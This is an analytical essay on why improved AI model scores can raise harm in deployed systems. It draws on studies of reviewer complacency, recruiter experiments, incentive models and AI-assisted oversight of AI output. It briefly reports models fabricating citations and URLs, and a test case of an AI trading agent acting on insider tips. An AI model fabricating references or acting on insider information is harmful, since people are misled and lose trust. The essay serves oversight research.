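# When improving a model's measured performance makes the deployed system less safe

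## How a better model can make a system less safe

An AI model can improve on every test its developer runs and still do more harm once people use it. A model score is a test result for the model alone, such as its accuracy, how often it refuses requests, how often users prefer its answers, or how often it misbehaves in a trial. Harm comes from a system, which is the model together with its users and reviewers, its tools and permissions, its safeguards, and the tasks people give it. When the model improves, the rest of the system changes too. People may check its work less, or give it more tasks or riskier ones, and these changes can outweigh the improvement.

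Invented references are a convenient example, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce citations to papers that nobody wrote. Newer models mostly do this less. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, reports an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and its successor GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In Naser's own audit the rate was 45.3% for the small model GPT-4o-mini and 11.4% for the later GPT-5-mini. (There are exceptions: Anthropic's Claude Haiku went from 48.8% to 56.8% between versions 3.5 and 4.5.)

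Meanwhile the number of invented references in the scientific literature rose. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references match no known work for innocent reasons such as bad formatting, so the paper counted only the excess over the rate before chatbots. The excess appeared in 2023 and grew most steeply from mid-2024. Extrapolating from data up to August, the paper estimates that four collections of papers contain 146,932 invented references for 2025. Moderation at the preprint server arXiv let through 78.8% of invented references, and 85.3% of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published article.

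These figures do not show that better models caused the rise. Researchers would probably have taken up chatbots anyway, and the same amount of use with GPT-3.5 might have produced even more false references. But a tool's error rate can clearly fall for years while the total number of errors rises. The two can also fall together. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI-invented material. The database holds 2,334 cases, but the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 during 2026, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools.

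Researchers disagree about how far safety is a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some safety measures work best inside the model, while others belong in the system or the setting where people use it. The reply seems right about where to intervene, but it does not refute the point that nobody can determine the amount of harm from the model alone. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expressed this point by calling safety an emergent property of the whole deployment.

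### A formula for expected harm

Four quantities determine how much harm to expect from a system:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

The error rate is the share of uses in which the model's output or action is wrong or harmful. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a person or another check corrects before they do harm. Severity is the average harm from an uncaught error, which is one that passes every check and takes effect. Exposure includes the number of uses, which can be counted, as well as how widely people use the model and with what permissions.

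Parts of this product appear in recent theoretical work. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) multiply the probability that the AI errs by the probability that the person then misses the error, because the finished work is wrong only if both happen. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, also multiplies by volume. Given the definitions above, the formula is true by definition, so the important question is how its factors affect one another. A model score usually measures only the error rate, but lowering the error rate can change the other three factors.

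Suppose a model errs in 5% of uses and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. A new version errs in 2% of uses, but the reviewers, who now see few mistakes, catch only 40% of them. Because the new version makes fewer errors, the organisation triples its use.

| | Old model | New model, same use | New model, triple use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
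| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 400 | 80 | 240 |
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 120 | 360 |
| Uncaught errors per use | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The model makes fewer than half as many errors per use, but each use is slightly more likely to end in an uncaught error. Because the model is also used more, uncaught errors rise from 100 to 360. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect. A manager with an error log would see caught errors fall from 400 to 240 and conclude that things were going well.

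How far can checking decline before it cancels an improvement? Write e₀ and c₀ for the old error rate and catch rate, and e₁ and c₁ for the new ones. Uncaught errors per use stay the same when e₁(1 − c₁) = e₀(1 − c₀), which gives a break-even catch rate of

c₁ = 1 − (1 − c₀) × e₀/e₁

If reviewers catch 80% of a model's errors and the error rate then halves, the break-even catch rate is 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 60%. If reviewers now catch less than that, the better model has made each use less safe. In the table, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, so the break-even was 50%, and the reviewers' catch rate had dropped below it.

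The better a system's checking, the smaller the drop in catch rate needed to cancel an improvement in the model. If the catch rate starts at 99%, a fall to 98% is enough to cancel a halving of the error rate. But if the new model's error rate is lower than the old system's rate of uncaught errors (1% in the example), each use is safer even if everyone stops checking. More use or more severe errors can still increase the total harm. If use triples while the error rate halves, the catch rate has to rise from 80% to about 87% just to keep the total number of uncaught errors the same.

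### Why people catch fewer errors

The worry that good automation produces bad supervisors is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and aircraft flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought people cannot do this job well. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring equipment closely after it has run acceptably for a long time. Their skills fade from disuse, yet they need more skill than average when they take over, because something unusual has probably gone wrong.

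Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on operator training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that people learn from the cases where the AI fails and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. As failures become rarer, the share of cases that people must work themselves to maintain their skill rises towards 100%. With the values the paper assumes for radiology, that share is already above 90%.

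Even without fatigue or lost skill, a rational person would check a better model less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI draft for as long as the expected harm from a missed defect justifies the time. Suppose a defect takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if it slips through. The worker then lets defects through in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the model's error rate, until the model errs less often than that and checking stops being worthwhile. Above that threshold, a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the defects that get through, because the drop in the catch rate exactly cancels the model's improvement. The worker catches about 92% of defects when the model errs in 10% of drafts, and about 58% when it errs in 2%.

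In this model, falling below the line requires a mistaken belief. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is lets through up to ten times as many defects. Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find defects affect the exact figures but not the direction of the effect. Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI as the reviewer. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it was given an error rate ten times too low than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs with the low rate and in none with the true rate. Because the reviewer was an AI, this isn't direct evidence about people.

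*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result for a worker who divides limited effort among many projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI always raises joint output. If the worker overrates it, joint output can fall over some range as the AI improves. Both papers point to over-reliance, which means accepting a model's wrong output when the person could have detected the error.

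Paying workers for correct results can also weaken checking. If the AI is nearly always right, a worker who approves everything earns almost as much as a careful one. Yin and colleagues prove that under simple schemes that pay per correct answer, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. They assume that workers care only about money and effort, which seems too harsh a view of doctors or engineers. Employers can also fix the problem by planting known errors and paying a bonus for finding them.

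### More uses and higher stakes

Total harm can grow even when checking gets no worse. In a hypothetical example from Naito, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications to an agency that decides whether they are safe to approve, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), although each review is more accurate than before. A jump of that size in applications is plausible. Naito notes that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

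The illustration holds the quality of review constant, which is optimistic. Reviewers have a fixed number of hours. When they receive more applications than they can review carefully in that time, they leave some unread or read them all more quickly, so the catch rate falls as the volume rises.

Failures can become more severe when people trust a better model with more dangerous work, or let it act where its predecessor could only advise. Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos Preview to a skilled mountain guide, who may lead clients into more danger than a novice would because a skilled guide can take them to more difficult places.

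### When the score itself is at fault

In the cases so far, the model has improved, as its score shows, and the danger comes from the people around it and how it is used. In other cases, the score leaves out harmful behaviour or even rewards it, so a developer who pursues a higher score gets a more harmful model.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited when answering DRBench, a set of research questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that runs many searches and writes a long report, had a top quality score on DRBench but also the highest rate of apparently invented addresses, 13.3%. The lowest rate was 3.0%. A comparable OpenAI agent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports alone don't explain the problem. A buyer who relied on the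 quality score would not have known that Gemini's agent had this problem.

The remedy depends on the cause. Developers can repair a score that omits or rewards the harm, and further testing of the model alone may be enough to reveal the problem. But if the score is right and reviewers have stopped checking the model's output, better tests of the model won't help, because they don't measure what the reviewers do. Both problems can occur together. A model that answers confidently instead of admitting it doesn't know may score well on accuracy and also discourage users from checking its answers.

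### Less safe than what?

A rise in uncaught errors does not by itself show that a system has become more dangerous, because the effect depends on what, if anything, the new uses replaced. In the worked example, the organisation added 20,000 uses, and 240 of them ended in an uncaught error. Suppose people had previously done those tasks by hand and made uncaught errors in 3% of them. Those 600 errors, plus 100 from the old model, made a total of 700. The total is now 360, so the expansion has made the world safer. If careful specialists had done the tasks with a 0.5% error rate, the earlier total was 200, and the expansion has made things worse. If nobody had done the tasks, the 240 errors are new, and one has to weigh them against whatever good the other 19,760 uses did.

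Lijo proposes measuring this directly by having auditors check finished work done with and without the tool, not knowing which is which, and then subtracting the defect rate for unaided work from the rate for work done with the tool. The difference is negative if the tool catches more human mistakes than it adds of its own. If the difference is positive, whether the tool is worth using depends on how long the added defects take to fix. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three defects per hundred tasks is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix on average.

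Naito objects that when errors do severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of failures is what matters, and an AI that errs less often than people can still produce more failures. This is a good reason to count totals as well as rates, but totals still need a baseline, since the total before the AI arrived may have been even higher. The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has to compare it in use with the old version in use, while a hospital deciding whether to buy any AI at all has to compare the AI in use with its doctors working alone.

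## Recruiters who were given a better algorithm

The claim that people check a better AI less carefully has so far rested on theory and observations of older machines. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) tested it by giving professional recruiters algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm did slightly worse than those with the poorer one. Judging by its citations, the paper is still unpublished (the HBS AI Institute lists it as a 2022 working paper).

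Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had measured each participant's maths, so, unlike in ordinary hiring, each decision could be checked against a right answer. A decision counted as correct if the recruiter picked someone above a set level of ability or rejected someone below it.

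Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The 75% and 85% algorithms came from an earlier study in which some 400 software engineers had tried to predict maths ability from the same data. The 85% algorithm was the best of their entries, and the 75% algorithm combined two middling ones. Recruiters read in their instructions how accurate their algorithm was. They judged four applications unaided and eight with the algorithm's help, with feedback after each. The results come from the 32 applications they then judged without feedback. After Dell'Acqua dropped 19 people who failed an attention check, 162 recruiters remained, or about 40 per group.

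| | No AI | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Near-perfect algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% (1.5) | 74.4% (1.4) | 84.8% (1.8) |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 (0.13) | 7.16 (0.12) | 7.84 (0.13) |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 (2.8) | 18.8 (1.7) | 18.8 (1.7) |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | 8.72 (0.43) | 8.23 (0.39) | 8.12 (0.45) |
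| Followed the algorithm | – | 53.1% (1.4) | 73.9% (0.8) | 84.9% (1.5) |

Each figure for the three AI groups is the average of the group without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated difference for that group. The standard errors of those differences are in brackets, in the units of each row.

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent 50% longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. Those with the 85% algorithm spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the poorer algorithm made people more attentive but the better one didn't make them less so. Some of the extra care may have worn off within the hour, since the 75% group spent 12.5 extra seconds per application in the first half of the task and 7.8 in the second. They opened hardly any more sections of each application, which suggests that they thought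 longer about the same information.

The result for accuracy is much weaker. The 75% group made one more correct decision per hundred than the 85% group, and if the algorithms had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about half the time (p = 0.52). The paper's stronger claim is based on the score that includes confidence, which runs from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a right one made with equal confidence. On that score the gap is 0.21 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). One extra correct decision per hundred can add at most 0.09 points, so more than half the gap must come from how confident recruiters felt.

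In the table, recruiters with either imperfect algorithm made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though for the 85% algorithm the improvement could easily be chance. These results don't support the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than even those with no AI.

### Where the mistakes came from

A recruiter with an algorithm decides correctly by following good advice or overriding bad advice, so recruiters' accuracy and how often they followed the algorithm give a rough estimate of how often each happened. In a hundred applications, the 75% algorithm made 25 errors and its recruiters overrode about 24, while the 85% algorithm made 15 and its recruiters overrode about 8. By this estimate, the catch rate fell from about 95% to 52%, far below the break-even of 91%, and uncaught errors rose from about one per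 hundred applications to seven.

These numbers depend heavily on how often the recruiters followed the algorithm. People who are right 72% of the time unaided are unlikely to have spotted 95% of an algorithm's errors, especially as the instructions described those errors as close calls. If the recruiters actually followed the 75% accurate algorithm in 65% of cases instead of 53%, the same recruiter accuracy would imply that they caught about 71% of its errors and missed about seven per hundred cases, as many as the other group missed.

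The calculation also shows a harm that the formula for expected harm omits, because the formula counts only the model's errors. Recruiters overrode correct advice in about 23 of every 100 applications with the 75% algorithm and 18 with the 85% one. These overrides account for most of the wrong decisions in both groups.

Dell'Acqua attributes the advantage of the poorer algorithm mainly to experienced recruiters. Among recruiters with considerable experience, the gain over no AI was 3.1 percentage points with the 75% algorithm and 1.0 with the 85% algorithm. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. The standard errors range from 1.7 to 3.8 points, so this pattern is suggestive at most.

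### A model of when to check

Dell'Acqua's explanation is a short mathematical model. A candidate is either good or bad, and the algorithm gives a signal s between 0 and 1. The signal has density a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for a bad one, where a is the algorithm's precision. At a = 1, every signal is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the algorithm is useless. As a grows, good candidates get signals closer to 1 and bad ones get signals closer to 0.

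The recruiter combines the signal with the prior probability p that a candidate is good. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Checking always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by C, so it yields 1 − C. Following the algorithm yields the probability that it is right, which is the larger of P and 1 − P. The recruiter therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

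A more precise algorithm makes unchecked decisions more reliable, but it also leads the recruiter to check fewer of them. The recruiter is always right with a useless algorithm, because they check everything, and is also always right with a perfect one, despite checking nothing. Recruiters make mistakes with algorithms between these extremes, so their accuracy must fall before it rises as precision improves.

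With even prior odds, a signal s makes the odds that the candidate is good [s/(1−s)]^(a−1). If C = 0.2, the recruiter stops checking once these odds pass 4 to 1 in either direction. The upper signal threshold t satisfies t/(1−t) = 4^(1/(a−1)), and the lower one is 1 − t. The recruiter accepts a bad candidate if the signal exceeds t, which has probability (1−t)^a. By symmetry, the recruiter rejects a good candidate with the same probability, so the pair's error rate is (1−t)^a.

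| Precision a | AI alone correct | Share checked | Catch rate | Pair correct | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 84% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 70% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 61% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

When the algorithm improves from 65% to 75%, the pair gets worse by 2.6 points. The algorithm has to reach about 97% before the pair does as well as it did with the 65% one.

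The last column is accuracy minus a penalty for checking, and it rises at every step, so the recruiter is not making a mistake by checking less. The employer loses only if a bad hire harms the employer more, relative to the recruiter's time, than it harms the recruiter. The treatment of saved time also explains an apparent conflict with Qi and Wang, in whose model a better AI always helps a worker who judges it accurately. They count total output, which rises when the worker puts saved time into more projects, while Dell'Acqua measures accuracy per decision, which saved time doesn't improve.

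Much of this depends on the assumption that checking never fails. Under that assumption, a recruiter with a useless algorithm is always right, so a useful algorithm can only make the pair less accurate at first. Suppose instead that a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, still at a cost of 0.2. The recruiter then stops checking at 70% certainty. The pair is right 90% of the time with a useless algorithm, and 86.7%, 87.0%, 92.2% and 97.9% of the time at the four precisions in the table. Accuracy still dips, but the dip is over before the algorithm reaches 87.5%. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and describes the curve as J-shaped instead of U-shaped when checking is imperfect.

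The model does not clearly predict the result of the experiment either, because its prediction depends on C, which nobody measured for the recruiters. Algorithms that are right 75% and 85% of the time correspond to a = 2 and a ≈ 2.7. With infallible checking and C = 0.2, the pair is right 96.0% of the time with the poorer algorithm and 95.9% with the better one. Lowering C to 0.1 favors the poorer algorithm, by 99.0% to 98.4%, and raising it to 0.3 favors the better one, by 92.9% to 91.0%.

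### Collins's criticism

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would remove the recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. If recruiters had always accepted the 85% algorithm's advice, they would have been right 85% of the time, but with their interventions the figure was 74.4%. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm added almost nothing. The economist might draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that employers should sometimes prefer a worse algorithm.

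The results with the near-perfect algorithm support Collins. Recruiters who knew that it was right more than 99% of the time still overrode it in about 15% of cases, and almost every override was a mistake. In Dell'Acqua's model, such distrust cannot do any damage, because a person who underrates the algorithm just checks more, and checking always gives the right answer. Real recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own, so distrust made them less accurate.

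Still, the task suited the algorithm, because only maths ability counted and engineers had built the algorithm to predict it from the same survey. Employers usually keep a person involved because the person may know something the algorithm doesn't, or because an applicant may have tailored a résumé to fool the algorithm. Neither reason applied in the experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether to remove recruiters from ordinary hiring.

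Collins also points out that the groups read different descriptions. The better algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the poorer one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that people barely react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the wording may have caused the effect. If so, an employer could keep the better algorithm and describe it more soberly. The eight practice rounds can't have taught recruiters much about their algorithm, since on average they would have seen two errors from the poorer one and about one from the better. Research on software that marks possible cancers on scans makes Collins's suspicion more plausible. *The message matters* cites several experiments in which the way such software presented its advice changed how many cancers people found, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer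 detection* links the software's benefit to how its fallibility is described.

Dell'Acqua also runs a regression that uses assignment to the better algorithm to estimate how following advice more often affects accuracy. The estimated effect is weakly negative. But the method is valid only if the algorithm's quality affects accuracy solely through how often recruiters follow its advice, which can't be right because a better algorithm also gives better advice.

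Collins expects the accuracy result not to replicate but is more hopeful about the results for time and effort, which seems fair. The extra ten seconds are more than three standard errors from zero, whichever part of the description caused them. It is doubtful that the better algorithm made decisions worse, but the data do support the claim that it helped little, which matters almost as much. The p-value implies that the better algorithm's effect on correct decisions, compared with the poorer one's, is probably between a loss of four points and a gain of two. A ten-point improvement in the algorithm therefore raised the joint accuracy of recruiter and algorithm by at most about two points. A company that chose between these algorithms by their test scores would have badly overestimated how much the better one would help.

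### Paying people to keep checking

Dell'Acqua's recruiters earned more for correct decisions, and a larger bonus might have kept them careful. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed why using bonuses to keep people careful gets harder as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that a worker values the effort of checking an item at 50 cents, and that checking reveals 80% of the AI's errors. The employer pays a fixed sum for each correct item. If the AI errs in 10% of items, checking raises the worker's chance of being paid by 8 percentage points, so checking is worthwhile only if the sum is at least $6.25. The minimum rises to $62.50 if the AI errs in 1% of items, and to $625 if it errs in 0.1%.

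Suppose each uncaught error costs the employer $10,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking an item takes 50 cents' worth of effort and saves $8 on average. But the employer would have to pay $625 per correct item to get the checking done, so it will sensibly let the errors through. According to Wharton, a rational firm in this position may limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

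Yin and colleagues extend the result to schemes that reward a worker's whole record instead of each item. Required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but they prove only that it grows at least logarithmically. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, that minimum triples for a worker who values every dollar equally, whereas pay per correct item rises a hundredfold. Better-designed contracts might therefore reduce the problem considerably.

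The paradox also depends on payments never being negative. In the example, a fine of $625 for each missed error would make checking worthwhile, and a worker who checked would lose about 12 cents per item to fines. Doctors and lawyers who face lawsuits or the loss of a licence are in a similar position. The paradox should be most serious for routine reviewers paid a flat rate, since an employer can't take much from them.

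Planting errors avoids the problem because the worker's reward then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. If the employer plants errors in 2% of items and pays $31.25 for each one found, checking earns the worker 50 cents per item on average, however good the AI is. Another remedy, from Wharton's summary, is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If nearly all the errors are in one tenth of the items, and workers know which tenth, the error rate there is about ten times the average. The payment per correct item then falls by a factor of about ten, and the employer needs to pay it on only that tenth of the items.

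### When checking stops all at once

In Dell'Acqua's model, checking declines smoothly as the algorithm improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that it can also collapse suddenly. In this paper's model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the amount of work given to the AI, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate all of it or none, and a tiny change in the AI can change which is best.

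With the paper's illustrative values, a worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and succeeds 75% of the time by hand. If manual work costs the worker 2, working by hand is worth 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2 = 2.5. For a worker who can't detect the AI's errors at all, handing the task to an AI that is right 60% of the time is worth 2.4, so the worker carries on by hand. If the AI improves to 61%, handing over the task is worth 2.54, so the worker hands everything over and the success rate falls from 75% to 61%.

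In the model, the worker is fully rational and knows exactly how good the AI is. The institution suffers because a failure harms it more than it harms the worker. People who are good at spotting the AI's errors can become more valuable with AI, so an average over all workers may hide a group whose work has got much worse. The drop in checking is probably less sudden in practice than in the model, since real workers differ and learn slowly. But a manager who sees no decline in checking after several upgrades can't assume that the next one will be harmless.

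### Missing what is rare

Incentives are one reason people miss errors, but even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this in 2005 after having participants search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Others have since found the effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage and skin lesions.

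Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed clinicians the same breast cancers in two settings. The clinicians missed 12% in a laboratory test where half the cases were cancers, and 30% during clinical work where about 1% were, according to a summary headed *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The settings differed in other ways too, but Evans and colleagues argue that clinicians should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, perhaps because its task was easy.

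*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else. But it greatly raised the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target (a standardised difference of 1.80). Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on lapses of attention.

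The shift was larger when participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. People who review AI output seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. They also often read text or code instead of searching an image, and these experiments don't show that the effect carries over to that work. The effect probably had little to do with Dell'Acqua's results, since errors in 15% or 25% of recommendations are not rare.

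In Wolfe's experiment, the effect would not be strong enough to cancel an improvement in a model. If the targets were AI errors, reducing them from 50% to 1% of items would cut uncaught errors from 3.5% of items to 0.3%, even though people missed four times as large a share. The outcome is less clear at lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those detection rates, an item present in 1% of searches would be missed in 0.08% of all searches, and one present in 0.15% would be missed in 0.11%. The actual frequencies were above 1% and below 0.15%, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it shows that the miss rate can rise about as fast as targets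 become rarer.

Planting targets also helps here, but for a different reason than in the theory of pay. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays known to contain a T, or mixed in a block where half did, with feedback each time, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Many other remedies had failed in earlier work, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a display they had not looked at.

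But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes and did not make them search more of the display. This is a problem for the planted errors that Yin and colleagues recommend, because their model treats effort as a single quantity that reduces every kind of error. Reviewers who get bonuses for spotting invented citations might become very good at that and still overlook a wrong dosage.

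## Reviewers who had AI help in checking AI output

Another obvious way to help reviewers is to give them an AI assistant, especially since AI output is becoming too long and complex for people to check alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had either of two kinds of AI help with people who had none. One kind slightly raised overall accuracy and the other slightly lowered it, but with either kind, people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes than people without help.

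The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. The cases came from eight test sets.

| Test set | What people had to decide | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two AI replies a user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 640 |
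| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 464 |
| BBEH-Safety | Answers to reasoning puzzles | 300 |
| FACTS | Answers to factual questions that need a web search | 300 |
| Diff-Aware | Questions about bias and fairness | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously | 106 |

In about half the cases, people judged an AI's behaviour, plans or replies, and in the rest they answered ordinary questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash also answered every case alone, so it was possible to count how often people were right where a model was wrong. Three people judged each case in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

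Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The suggestions appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that people would not simply choose the answer it was most confident in. Another group used Gemini, which split each case into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

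### What one average concealed

Committees were right in 62.5% of cases without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks, so help seems to have made little difference overall. The results look different when the cases are split by whether the model had answered them correctly by itself.

| Committee's accuracy | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
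| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet was wrong in about 35 of every 100 cases. Unaided committees got 13 of those right, while committees with Sonnet's suggestions got 7 right. On the other 65 cases, the committees' correct answers rose from 50 to 55 with the suggestions. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the average hardly changes. (The "model right" column is calculated from the study's other figures.)

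Whether this matters depends on the committee's purpose. An organisation that adopts the committee's answer loses almost nothing with suggested answers and gains two points with subtasks. But if the committee's job is to catch the model's errors, it now catches about two fifths fewer of them. Cases that both the model and the committee get wrong rise from about 22 to 28 in every 100 with suggested answers, and from about 23 to 29 with subtasks.

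Part of this loss is only potential, because someone still has to decide which answer to use when the committee and the model disagree. A referee who always chose correctly between Sonnet and the unaided committees would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing automatically, mostly by comparing confidence. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the better source alone.

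The result on robots is the most worrying for safety. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. The share of unsafe plans that got through therefore rose from about 10% to 19% with suggested answers and 15% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans went up.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions don't identify causal effects. They recruited for each condition separately, and their records don't establish that assignment was random. The problem is serious for the robot plans, because only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, about 175 each, while 43 people shared the judgements made with subtasks. A few able or well-practised people could account for the difference. On FACTS and CulturalBench, the models could search the web when answering by themselves but not when helping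 people. That may be why suggested answers lowered accuracy on FACTS by 26 points.

The main result is harder to attribute to differences in reviewer ability. If the aided groups had simply contained weaker reviewers, they should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. Instead, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers.

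### How the help misled people

Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. They would have done better by picking at random. Since they couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, its rationales probably persuaded them.

In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and disclosed the tips in its report to a manager. The correct verdict was that the report was not deceptive, which all three unaided people chose. Sonnet's suggestions included arguments for both verdicts, and all three people who saw them chose the wrong one. They were less confident on average than the unaided people, so they seem to have had doubts and deferred anyway.

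Subtasks were meant to direct human effort to the parts the AI was unsure of, but on CulturalBench Gemini filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers. In an Attune case about two replies to a worried writer, Gemini's subtasks were to judge which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and its answers favoured the wrong reply. All three people with AI help agreed with it. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 for the unaided people, who all chose correctly. The people with AI help worked longer, but on questions the AI had framed, so falling effort, which mattered in the recruitment experiment, can't explain a case like this.

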